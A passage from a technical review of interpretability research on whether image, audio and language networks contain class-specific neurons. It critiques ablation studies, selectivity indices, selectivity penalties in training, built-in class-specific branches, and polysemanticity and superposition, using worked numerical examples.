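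A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. Barrett and colleagues describe the result better when they say that some highly selective neurons were critical for individual classes and many were unimportant. Someone who picks out neurons by their selectivity will therefore include many that the network can do without.

Taking the largest loss over hundreds of classes also introduces noise. Suppose removing a channel has no systematic effect on any class, but turns 4% of the images in each class from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right. With 200 test images per class, as in the places experiment, the net change in a class typically varies by about 2 points. The largest loss among 365 classes would be about 6 points by chance, and on ImageNet, with 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, it would be about 13. Losses of 23 and 50 points are far larger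 than this, but a loss of 10 points in the worst-hit class is weaker evidence of a real effect than it seems. The same noise would weaken the correlation with selectivity, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger than −0.22.

Mixing layers can distort the correlation too. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. They averaged each result over 35 to 50 networks. Their version of selectivity records only whether a neuron is on or off, and asks how much the probabilities of these two states change for its most distinctive class y:

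KL selectivity = max over y of Σ_t P(t | y) log₂ [P(t | y) / P(t)]

Here t is "on" or "off", P(t | y) is the probability of that state for images of class y, and P(t) is its probability over all images. A neuron that is on for every truck and off for the other nine classes scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A neuron that is on for five classes and off for the other five scores 1 bit. Averaging over the classes instead of taking the maximum gives the *mutual information*, which is 0.47 bits for the truck neuron and 1 bit for the other, so the order reverses.

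Both scores generally rise with depth, but removing neurons does more damage in early layers. Suppose that two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them causes drops of 4 and 5 points. Two neurons in a later layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them causes drops of 1 and 2 points. The more selective neuron matters more within each layer, but when all four neurons are compared, the more selective ones seem to matter less. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

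When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons within each layer, removing the high-scoring ones generally did more damage than removing random ones, at least in networks with ReLU. They argue that this resolves the conflict with Morcos and colleagues, but it probably resolves only part of the conflict, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each layer and found it negative in early layers and absent in later ones. The type of network may explain the rest. Morcos and colleagues used convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship when they used batch normalisation in their own networks.

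### Neurons that can replace one another

Single ablation can miss a neuron that the network uses. In the four-neuron example, it missed neuron b because a silent neuron took over. Amjad and colleagues therefore used *cumulative ablation*. They ranked the neurons, removed them one after another without putting any back, and measured accuracy along the way.

In the CIFAR-10 network, the fourth hidden layer has 500 neurons. The researchers had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked ones before the network lost its ability to classify, even though 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. In the third hidden layer, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active, and keeping only those 70 had a negligible effect. By contrast with the fourth layer, removing those same 70 left the network unable to classify.

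These figures are for all classes together, but the same thing could happen within one class. If a network has 25 truck neurons and any 10 of them are enough to recognize trucks, removing them one after another changes nothing until the sixteenth is gone. A test that removes only one neuron at a time and keeps the rest would suggest that the network has no truck neurons.

For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed channels one after another from the last convolutional layer, each time choosing the channel whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five channels lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random channels made a negligible difference.

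This is good evidence that classes depend on small groups of neurons, but the researchers seem to have used the same validation images to choose the channels and to measure the damage. That would exaggerate the effect compared with removing random groups, which weren't chosen using those images. For the chosen groups, they also report only the damage to the target class. The ten channels that matter most for bedrooms probably include the bed channel, which matters even more for youth hostels, so removing them probably damages that class too.

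In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) looked at single neurons and pairs in a network small enough to examine completely. The network has hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and recognises 94.6% of MNIST digits. The table gives some results for the first hidden layer.

| Neuron removed | Loss of overall accuracy, in points | Effect on single digits |
|---|---|---|
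| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | mainly affects 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | 1 loses far more than any other digit |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect |

Neuron 19 looks like an expert for the digit 1. Removing it lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, close to the roughly 10 points that would be lost by failing completely on one of ten equally common digits. But this layer has only 20 neurons, which leaves little room for spares. Morcos and colleagues found many dispensable selective neurons in an MNIST network with layers of up to 2,048 neurons, and that larger size may be why removing any one of them did so little.

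Meyes and colleagues then removed neurons from the first layer in pairs. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two single removals added together. For one pair, the network classified more than half of all sixes correctly when either neuron was removed alone, but misclassified those same sixes when both were removed. The researchers conclude that some neurons represent the same features.

Another possible explanation is that a classifier picks the highest score, so it can lose part of its evidence without changing its answer. Suppose that 6 beats the next digit by 3 points, and that one neuron adds 2 points to 6's score for a closed loop and another adds 2 for a curved upper stroke. Removing either neuron leaves 6 ahead by 1, while removing both puts it behind by 1. The two neurons respond to different features, and neither compensates for the loss of the other. Under either explanation,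 anyone who looks for experts by testing neurons one at a time will underestimate how much a class depends on them. Testing every pair is feasible with 20 neurons, which form 190 pairs, but the roughly 4,000 channels of VGG-16 form about 8 million.

Accuracy on some digits improved in these experiments, and Zhou and colleagues also saw small gains in some classes. A gain in one class can be a side effect of suppressing another. If a neuron raises the score for 3, it will sometimes make the network mistake a 5 for a 3, and removing it corrects those mistakes.

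Meyes and colleagues also tested how well a damaged network recovers. They removed a quarter of the channels from one of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and retrained the layers after the damaged one on ImageNet. After one pass through the training images, top-five accuracy was back within a percentage point of its original level. This is a further reason not to treat a retrained ticket as a record of what the original network used, because pruning could remove every neuron a class depends on and retraining could build replacements.

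### Random damage also differs between classes

Removing neurons can hurt one class more than others even if those neurons have no particular connection to it. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained small convolutional networks on three image collections. They removed a random half of the neurons from one layer at a time and averaged the results over 100 selections. In the MNIST network, performance fell most on the digit 7 and least on the digit 3. In a network for handwritten Japanese characters, removing half the first layer's channels reduced performance by 30.9 points on one character and 0.4 on another.

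If those channels had come from a search for neurons specific to the first character, the result would have looked like a success. Studies therefore need to report a random baseline for every class, not just for overall accuracy. It is unclear why some classes are more fragile. Classes that were difficult for the intact network tended to lose more in two of the three networks, but with only ten classes each, neither correlation was statistically significant.

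The 2020 paper also adapts the selectivity index to measure damage instead of activation:

ablation effect selectivity = (Δ_max − Δ_rest) / (Δ_max + Δ_rest)

Δ_max is the largest change in accuracy for any class, and Δ_rest is the average change for the others. The neuron whose removal lowers accuracy by 45 points on trucks and 1 point on other classes scores 44/46, or 0.96. This measure is closer to the definition of a class expert than the activation index, but it does not reflect the size of the damage. A neuron whose removal lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on trucks and does not affect other classes gets a perfect score of 1. Meyes and colleagues conclude that no single indicator, whether activation, selectivity or the effect of ablation, is enough to establish a neuron's importance.

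### Four hundred neurons for drill holes

The clearest example of neuron removal destroying one class and sparing the others comes from a classifier for Mars rover photographs. Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations*, trained an AlexNet to distinguish close-up rocks, distant landscapes, drill holes, other rover parts and the sun. They scored the neurons in one of its large fully connected layers by integrated gradients, which measures each neuron's contribution to an output as the whole layer's activations are scaled up from zero. They ranked the neurons by their average contribution to the drill-hole output over the training images, then switched them off from the highest rank down.

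Removing the top 400 of the layer's 3,894 live neurons reduced accuracy on drill holes to zero and did not affect the other four classes. The next class to decline was other rover parts, but only after about 3,500 removals. With no neurons left, the network labelled every image a close-up rock.

The weights stayed fixed and the separation was complete, so the experiment meets most of the test for a class expert. However, the test set has only 153 images, of which about 28 would show drill holes if the proportions match those in training. This is large enough to establish that accuracy collapsed but too small to rule out minor damage to other classes, since misclassifying one photograph of the sun would lower that class's accuracy by between 4 and 5 percentage points. Whether 400 neurons, a tenth of the live layer, count as a "small group" is also debatable.

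A bigger difficulty is that the researchers ranked the neurons by how much each one raises the drill-hole output, so removing the top 400 should lower that output whatever the neurons respond to. Some might raise it equally for every image, like the constant neuron h₃ in the truck-and-cat example. Removing enough of these could stop the network from ever answering "drill hole", without removing any information about which images show one. It wouldn't hurt the other classes and might help them. Replacing the 400 activations with their averages, as in the earlier list of checks, would show whether this happened.

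Lundstrom and colleagues also argue for specialisation by comparing the top neurons for each class. They ranked the neurons separately on each class's images, listed the top 5% for each of the five classes, and found that most of the listed neurons appeared on only one list. But if the five lists were random, on average 90% of the listed neurons would appear on only one. The lack of overlap is therefore no evidence that the neurons specialise, and it adds no support to the ablation result.

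### Selective pruning in transformers

*Transformers* are the networks behind current language models, and some classify images. They alternate between attention layers, which move information between words or parts of an image, and layers of ordinary neurons. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) removed ordinary neurons from a vision transformer (ViT) and from Mistral 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. They targeted the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, such as fish or insects, in the ViT and collections of text on different subjects in Mistral.

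Their method, *selective pruning*, compares how active a neuron is on the target data and on a broad reference set:

score = (mean |activation| on the target data) / (ε + mean |activation| on the reference data)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 2.0 on fish and 0.5 on the reference images scores about 4. Pochinkov and colleagues remove enough of the highest-scoring neurons to lower accuracy on the target by a chosen amount. The formula in the paper swaps the two averages, which would give the highest scores to neurons that respond *least* to the target. This is presumably a misprint, since removing the selected neurons hurt performance on the target more than on most other data.

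On average, the selected neurons made up 12.5% of the neurons in the ViT (about 4,600) and 3.4% of those in Mistral (about 15,600). These shares varied considerably between targets.

The researchers removed neurons until accuracy on the target category had fallen by a set amount, so the finding is how the removal affected the other categories. In the ViT, related categories tended to lose accuracy together, insects with other invertebrates and fish with aquatic mammals and reptiles. Removing neurons for category A could hurt accuracy on B more than removing neurons for B hurt accuracy on A. The method was also much less selective when the researchers aimed to reduce accuracy on the target by 80% instead of 50%. They attribute this to the attention layers, which they left intact.

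For Mistral, the aim was a 20% relative drop in next-token accuracy. The table gives accuracy for three of the targets as a percentage of the original model's. The medical questions come from a collection of exam questions.

| Neurons removed for | Accuracy on the target text | Accuracy on other material |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 78 | college biology questions 75; chemistry text 96 |
| Abstracts of medical papers | 80 | professional medicine questions 62; computer code 100 |
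| Philosophy papers | 78 | European Parliament proceedings 44 |

The biology and medicine results fit the idea that the model has neurons for particular subjects, but the philosophy result does not. Removing the neurons selected for philosophy reduced accuracy on the parliamentary proceedings to 44%, whereas removing those selected for the proceedings themselves reduced it only to 78%. The label on the target data was therefore a poor guide to what the removed neurons did. The philosophy collection may contain enough foreign-language text for the method to select neurons that handle languages other than English.

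### The same pattern in untrained models

Pochinkov and colleagues also compared the groups of neurons selected for different targets. For groups N_i and N_j, they calculated |N_i ∩ N_j| / |N_i|, the share of the first group that also belongs to the second. They found similar patterns when they repeated the selection in untrained models with random weights. Pairs of categories whose groups overlapped heavily in the trained ViT often overlapped heavily in the random one too, though by different amounts.

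Neurons in an untrained network respond differently to blue images and green ones, because random weights applied to different pixels give different sums. If photographs of fish and of whales both contain a lot of blue water, the selection will pick many of the same neurons for both. Overlap between related categories can therefore come from similar images, and doesn't show that the network has learned to use the same neurons for those categories. The same doubt applies to masks for related classes, such as the cat and dog tickets, when they aren't compared with an untrained network.

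Only the difference between the trained and untrained models can be attributed to training. After training, the largest overlaps were smaller, particularly between dissimilar categories. Some related categories that had shared few neurons, such as the two vehicle categories, shared more. Training therefore seems to change the groups, but less than the trained model's overlaps alone would suggest. With only one random version of each model, it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to chance.

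Pochinkov and colleagues interpret the similarity as evidence for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis. This seems mistaken, because the hypothesis is about training subnetworks and they didn't train any. They also drew new random weights for the comparison instead of using the trained models' initial weights, so neurons in the same position in a random model and a trained model are unrelated.

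The control doesn't undermine the ablation results in the same way, since those depend on what the trained model does without the selected neurons. But it does mean that the selection of a group of neurons is little evidence that the model relies on them until someone removes them and measures the effect.

The researchers also grouped the neurons in each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights. The neurons selected for a target were concentrated in fewer clusters in the trained models than in the random ones, most clearly in early layers of the ViT and in both early and late layers of Mistral. This is better evidence that training produces groups of related neurons, although a model may still be able to recognise a category without a cluster that responds to it.

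### Class-specific neurons in an audio model

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) applies the same approach to sound. It examines a transformer trained to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings. The transformer has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. This training did not teach the model any classes, so the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on its output to classify music or speech.

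To find class-specific neurons, they used the *entropy* of each neuron's activation across the classes. P_c is the share of recordings in class c for which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each P_c by the sum over all classes gives shares p_c that add up to 1, and

entropy = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

A neuron that is active for only one class has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active for all ten classes has the maximum entropy, log 10, which is about 2.30 with natural logarithms. A neuron that is active for 80% of classical pieces, 80% of jazz pieces and 5% of pieces in each of the other eight genres has an entropy of 1.47.

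Kawamura and colleagues first discard the least active 5% of neurons, because entropy alone would also select a neuron that was active for a single classical recording and nothing else. They then take the 1% with the lowest entropy from the rest (2% for two collections with about 50 classes), and finally choose the neurons most often active for each class.

This procedure always yields about 350 candidates, however unselective the network is, because some neurons must be in the lowest 1%. For recordings in six languages, the method found an average of 199 specific neurons per language, or about 1,195 in total. With 350 candidates, the average candidate would have to count as specific to more than three of the six languages. "Class-specific" is therefore a loose description, and the case for it depends on the ablation tests.

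In the first of these two tests, the researchers switched off 26 neurons that the method had selected for both classical music and jazz. In the second, they switched off 22 neurons selected for both angry and happy speech. They compared each result with the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

As expected, removing the 22 neurons lowered accuracy on angry and happy speech and changed it little for other emotions, while removing random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. Since the 22 neurons matter for both emotions and make up only 0.06% of the network's neurons, they might be a small group specialized for excited speech.

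The music result was different. The intact model had identified every classical and jazz piece correctly, and switching off the neurons attributed to those two classes reportedly improved its results on country and pop. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the model had relied too much on these neurons and so misclassified some country and pop. That is plausible, since removing a neuron that favours jazz could correct pieces the model had wrongly called jazz. The improvement also means that the neurons affected the model's answers, but it is no evidence that the model relies on them to recognise classical music or jazz.

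The random baseline is also too easy to beat. The researchers selected neurons that are often active for these classes, while a random neuron may be inactive for most of the recordings, where switching it off changes nothing. A stricter test would compare the 26 neurons with others from the same layers that are active just as often for classical music and jazz but are also active for the other genres. If removing those did as much damage, frequent activity would explain the effect, and selecting for low entropy would have added nothing.

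## Training networks with more or fewer class-selective neurons

Ablation can't show whether a network had to develop class-selective neurons to become accurate, or whether more of them would have improved it, because it removes a neuron after the other weights have developed alongside it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested both by changing how selective the neurons become during training.

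### Adding selectivity to the training loss

SGD can raise or lower any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, and the class selectivity index is such a quantity. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added it to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × S

S is the selectivity index averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many neurons don't dominate. It excludes the output layer, which has to be selective. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. With α = −1, lowering S from 0.35 to 0.25 reduces the total loss if the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.1.

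The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and a ResNet-20 and a VGG-16 variant trained on CIFAR-10. Each setting had 20 training runs. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity.

| Network | Usual selectivity | Reduced selectivity | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
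| ResNet-20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet-20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | −2 |
| VGG-16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG-16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | −1 |

A neuron with an index of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its top class as to the others on average. At 0.03, the ratio is only 1.06. These networks could therefore lose most of their selectivity and still perform almost as well, and ResNet-18 performed better with less of it.

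Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest α tested, 0.1. At α = 5, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 25%. In ResNet-20, the reward also produced many dead neurons. Replacing ReLU with a version that lets some negative signal through eliminated the dead neurons but didn't restore accuracy, which suggests that they didn't cause the loss.

The results also depended on the layer. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet-18's accuracy and made little difference to ResNet-20's. In the last three layers, it improved ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet-20's. The case against selectivity is therefore weakest in the late layers, where class experts are most likely to be.

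### Whether the selectivity disappeared or moved

A neuron's index can fall without the neuron losing any information about classes. If training adds 10 to the earlier truck neuron's activation for every image, its averages rise from 3.0 and 0.5 to 13.0 and 10.5, and its index drops from 0.71 to 0.11. The next layer can subtract the 10. Training could also spread the information over several non-selective neurons whose weighted sum still separates trucks from everything else.

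Leavitt and Morcos checked for both possibilities. For each neuron, they took the images that activate it most strongly and calculated the share that belongs to the most common class. The penalty also lowered this share, which adding a constant doesn't affect. They then searched each layer for the weighted sums of neurons with the highest selectivity. On average, the highest selectivity they could find fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than move selectivity from single neurons to combinations.

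The exceptions were the last two convolutional layers, where the highest selectivity hardly changed. In those layers, the penalty seems to have changed how the neurons represent the classes while leaving the class information available. This makes sense because the output layer computes class scores from weighted sums of the activations of the neurons below it.

The low average also doesn't rule out a small number of very selective neurons. In an extreme case, 3% of VGG-16's roughly 4,000 channels could have an index of 1 and the rest an index of 0. The average would then be 0.03, with about 12 fully selective channels for each of the ten classes.

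### Selective neurons in the first epochs

If networks can do without selective neurons, it is puzzling that ordinary training produces them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* by following ResNet-50s through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet.

Selectivity rose sharply within the first epoch, after about 2,000 batches of images. In the first three of the network's four groups of layers, it fell over the next few epochs and settled between about 0.2 and 0.4. In the last group, it stayed high, at about 0.7.

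At different points in training, Ranadive and colleagues removed more and more neurons from one group of layers at a time, either starting with the most selective or in random order. They rescaled accuracy to compare the inaccurate early networks with the later ones. Removing selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later in the first and third groups, and this pattern was less clear in the second. However, random removal did more damage than removing selective neurons at every epoch in all three groups. In the last group, removing selective neurons did more damage than random removal throughout training.

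The researchers measured overall accuracy, which barely changes when a network gets worse at one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The comparison with random removal is therefore weak evidence that selective neurons in earlier layers don't matter to their own classes. For the same reason, the result for the last group is good evidence that the trained network uses its selective neurons there.

Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the first three groups, with α = −20. Applying the penalty from the start of training lowered accuracy, which had not recovered after 60 epochs. When the penalty began after one to five epochs, the network did almost as well as one trained without the penalty. They conclude that selectivity is critical early in training, and that the selective neurons left in early and intermediate layers are a vestige of that period.

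Two details weaken this conclusion. A network whose penalty was removed after four epochs caught up by about epoch 20, so missing the early rise in selectivity seems to delay learning rather than prevent it. The penalty was also very strong. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9, and at α = −20, lowering average selectivity by 0.35 reduces the loss by 7.0. At the start of training, reducing selectivity could therefore lower the loss as much as learning to classify every image perfectly. With α = −1, penalising selectivity from the beginning made little difference. Testing an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property of the neurons would help show whether the harm came from losing selectivity or from the competing goal.

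Even so, the study makes it hard to call selectivity irrelevant in general. Its role differs between layers and seems to change during training. If the vestige explanation is right, a selective neuron in an early layer may show what the network relied on in its first epochs but little about what it relies on after training. This would explain why ablating some selective neurons barely affects a trained network.

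### Neurons trained to serve one class

Other researchers have tried to make networks easier to interpret by building class experts into them. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, did this in the last convolutional layer. (Their filters are channels, and so neurons in the sense used here.)

Their method learns a table of gates between 0 and 1, with a row for each class and a column for each neuron. In one of every three epochs, it multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's gate for the image's true class. If a neuron's gate is 1 for trucks and 0 for cats, the network has to recognise cats without it in those epochs. A penalty keeps most gates near 0, but each neuron's largest gate is always 1, so every neuron can be used for at least one class. The gates are not used in the other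 epochs or in testing, when the true class isn't available to the network.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 trained this way reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for ordinary training. On six animal classes from another dataset, a larger network reached 85.2%, compared with 84.5%. But on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 67.8%, two points below the ordinary network's 69.8%. Liang and colleagues say the method does not sacrifice accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the ImageNet result. One possible reason for the loss is that this layer has only 512 neurons for 1,000 classes. The gates in the table add up to about 820, which is less than one full neuron per class.

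Liang and colleagues then removed the neurons whose gate for aeroplanes was above 0.5 from the CIFAR-10 network, and it could no longer recognise aeroplanes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10% of its neurons that responded most strongly to aeroplanes. Both networks probably lost a similar number of neurons, since the layer has 64 and the gated network assigns about six to each class.

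This is direct evidence that training can make a class depend on a small group of neurons. The comparison is less informative about ordinary networks, because choosing neurons by average activation also picks those that respond strongly to every class. Choosing neurons by their contribution to the aeroplane score might have done more damage.

### Branches assigned before training

Avranas and Kountouris (2022), in *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt*, assigned larger parts of a network to classes before training. They modified ResNeXt, a network made of blocks that each send their input through several parallel branches and add up the results. Their CIFAR-10 network has ten branches per block. All classes share the early blocks, but each class uses only five branches in the middle blocks and three in the last ones. They chose the classes' sets of branches to be as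 different as possible, so no two classes share more than one of their three branches in the last blocks. They did not take into account how similar the classes are.

For each block with assigned branches, training adds this term to the loss:

coding loss = (1/N) Σ_n (r × E_n − w_n)⁴

N is the number of branches, and r is the share of them assigned to each class. w_n is 1 if branch n is assigned to the image's class and 0 otherwise. E_n is the branch's average squared output, rescaled so that the values sum to N across all branches. With ten branches and r = 0.3, the loss is zero if the three assigned branches each have an E_n of 10/3 and the other seven output zero. Training also switches off branches at random to keep them from depending too much on one another.

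| Dataset | Ordinary ResNeXt | Coded ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet | 79.5% | 80.2% |

Accuracy improved on all three datasets, but the ordinary networks also lacked the random switching, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of specialisation. Stricter specialisation lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, replacing the fourth power in the coding loss with a square, which tolerates small deviations less, reduced accuracy to 93.1%, and using the absolute value reduced it to 87.1%. On CIFAR-100, making the early blocks specialise too reduced accuracy from 78.8% to 77.9%. This fits Leavitt and Morcos's finding that selectivity is less necessary in early layers.

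Avranas and Kountouris tested the specialisation by removing branches from one block. Accuracy fell when they removed branches assigned to an image's class, and tended to rise slightly when they removed the others. They then extracted a yes/no classifier for each class by keeping only its branches and its row of the output layer, without further training. For CIFAR-10, these classifiers had 38% of the original weights. The table gives their average results, and the last column is calculated from precision and recall.

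| Yes/no classifier for one CIFAR-10 class | Precision | Recall | Other images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from Coded ResNeXt | 93% | 77% | about 0.6% |
| Extracted from ordinary ResNeXt | 13% | 56% | about 42% |
| The whole ordinary ResNeXt | 79% | 94% | about 3% |

These subnetworks accept far fewer images from other classes than the single-class tickets that Stefański and colleagues trained in 2026, which accepted 26% of such images, though the two studies used different networks.

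The ordinary ResNeXt may still have class-specific branches despite its poor result. Its training doesn't assign particular branches to aeroplanes, so extracting branches by a predetermined assignment keeps an essentially arbitrary set. A fairer comparison would search the ordinary network for the best branches for each class, as the mask methods do.

The separation also depends on adding the branches' outputs together. When Avranas and Kountouris passed them on side by side instead, the precision of the extracted classifiers fell below 20%. They suggest that later blocks could then detect which branches were inactive and use this as evidence about the class. In the truck-and-cat example, the fur neuron's inactivity helps to identify a truck in the same way.

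Even in Coded ResNeXt, a class's branches don't fully meet the definition of a class expert, because other classes use them too. In the last blocks, aeroplanes use branches 1, 4 and 7. Removing these would also remove one of the three branches used by each of cars, birds, cats, deer, ships and trucks. Only dogs, frogs and horses would keep all three. On ImageNet, each branch in the last blocks serves about 250 classes. Only the combination of branches is specific to a class, and each branch contains many neurons.

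### Needing selectivity and using it

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue from the penalty experiments that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for anyone trying to understand networks. This goes further than the experiments support. They show that a network trained under a penalty can do without selective neurons, but a network trained normally may still rely on the ones it has, just as a right-handed person who could have learned to write with the left hand still uses the right.

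Penalising selectivity late in training has the same limitation. In Ranadive and colleagues' experiments, the weights kept changing while the penalty applied. The network may have relied on selective neurons when the penalty began and then replaced them, just as VGG-19 recovered after losing a quarter of the channels in a layer. Evidence about which neurons a trained network relies on has to come from interventions that leave its other weights unchanged, such as the ablation tests. In those tests, networks relied on some selective neurons and barely needed many others.

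Coded ResNeXt and the gated networks show that a network can have class-specific parts and still be accurate, but their training methods created those parts, so the results don't show that ordinarily trained networks rely on them. The results also weaken the claim that selectivity beyond the usual level is harmful in itself. Leavitt and Morcos rewarded every neuron below the output layer for responding to a single class, whereas Avranas and Kountouris left the early layers general and let several classes share each branch. The harm may come from imposing selectivity everywhere, or from leaving too few neurons for features that many classes need.

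A more direct test would combine the two kinds of experiment by training one network normally and another with the selectivity penalty, then removing neurons one at a time from both and measuring the damage to each class. If removing a single neuron damaged a single class just as much in the penalised network, the selectivity index would be measuring the wrong property. If this happened only in the ordinary network, and the damage grew with the neuron's selectivity, the ordinary network would be using selective neurons that it could have learned to work without.

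## Whether the single neuron is the right unit

Masks, ablation tests and the selectivity index all divide a network into neurons and measure what each one does. This works best if each neuron responds to one kind of thing, but many neurons seem to respond to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If the neurons in a truck mask are polysemantic, a list of them may explain little about how the network recognizes trucks, even if the network uses every one.

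### Six classes in four neurons

The usual explanation for polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features, is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. As the title of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* indicates, the two terms are not interchangeable. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one possible cause. Polysemanticity can also arise when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Suppose one neuron computes wheels + fur and another computes wheels + 2 × fur. Both respond to both features, and the next layer can recover fur by subtracting the first from the second.

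A small example shows how superposition would affect a search for class experts. Suppose a network has four neurons and six classes, and each class switches on a different pair of neurons: trucks 1 and 2, cats 1 and 3, ships 1 and 4, dogs 2 and 3, frogs 2 and 4, and horses 3 and 4. The score for each class is the sum of its own two neurons minus the sum of the other two. A truck then scores 2 for "truck", −2 for "horse" and 0 for everything else, and the network classifies all six classes correctly.

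A mask that keeps neurons 1 and 2 is sound for trucks, because it leaves every score for a truck unchanged and both neurons were active in the intact network. But neuron 1 also supplies half the evidence for cats and half for ships. Ablating it makes a truck's score for its own class tie with its scores for dog and frog, and cats and ships end up in similar ties. Ablating both neurons damages every class except horses. No single neuron in this network is specific to trucks, although the network recognises them perfectly. The combination of neurons 1 and 2 is specific to trucks, but a list of neurons doesn't show how the network combines them.

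This packing fails when a photograph contains both a truck and a horse, because all four neurons switch on and every class scores 0. Superposition is therefore plausible mainly for features that rarely occur together.

According to *Complete or Sparse* (2026), the statistically best code has individual neurons that each match one underlying variable if those variables are sparse and distinct, activations cannot be negative, and there are enough neurons. With too few neurons, the best code spreads the variables over many neurons. These results describe the best possible code, which SGD may not find.

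*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters by training small classifiers to detect more than 100 features from a few neurons at a time. Early layers seemed to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature. Like refitted last layers, these classifiers show what information can be decoded from the neurons, but not whether the network relies on it.

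### Pruning the inputs to one neuron

Pruning can help to examine a polysemantic neuron if the search preserves that neuron's activation instead of a class score. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez did this in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022). They scored each convolutional kernel by how much it mattered to a chosen neuron and removed the low-scoring ones. A kernel here is the small set of weights that connects one channel to a channel in the next layer. The remaining kernels form a *circuit*, a subnetwork that computes the neuron's response. They could also preserve the response to particular images only, which gives a smaller circuit for part of what the neuron does.

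For the cat-and-car neuron, one would run the search once on cats and once on cars. If the cat circuit runs through detectors of ears and the car circuit through detectors of headlights, the neuron has two separate sets of inputs. A class explanation could then include the connections into the neuron, which are more specific than the neuron itself. If both circuits run through the same detectors of slanted edges, the neuron is probably responding to something cats and cars share. The comparison needs the same baseline as class masks, because two searches on different cat photographs would also give somewhat different circuits.

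*DUNE* (2026) describes another way of splitting neurons, into *subunits* that each respond to a narrower pattern. In a small Gemma language model, it split three neurons into 24, 19 and 24 subunits. One of these neurons responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet before splitting it scored 0.93 on an automated test of how well a written description fits a neuron. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has only one meaning.

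### Neurons racing for the same job

Naming an expert is difficult, perhaps partly because several neurons learn the same thing. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, described three processes by which this happens in networks with one hidden layer and two classes.

The first is *alignment*. A neuron's incoming weights form a direction in the space of possible images. Early in training, this direction turns towards a target. Among the images that activate the neuron, the target is roughly the sum of those in one class minus the sum of those in the other. Neurons that start in similar directions respond to similar images, so they turn towards the same target.

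The second is *unlocking*. A neuron far from its target mostly turns and hardly grows. As it gets close, its weights start to grow quickly. If a is the length of the incoming weights times the length of the outgoing weights, then before the loss begins to fall

a(t) ∝ exp(λ × g × cos δ × t)

Here λ is the learning rate, g is the strength of the error signal, δ is the angle between the neuron and its target, and t is time. Suppose two neurons start at the same size, one 20° from the target (cosine 0.94) and the other 60° away (cosine 0.50). When λ × g × t reaches 5, the first neuron is e^(5 × 0.44), or about 9, times as large as the second.

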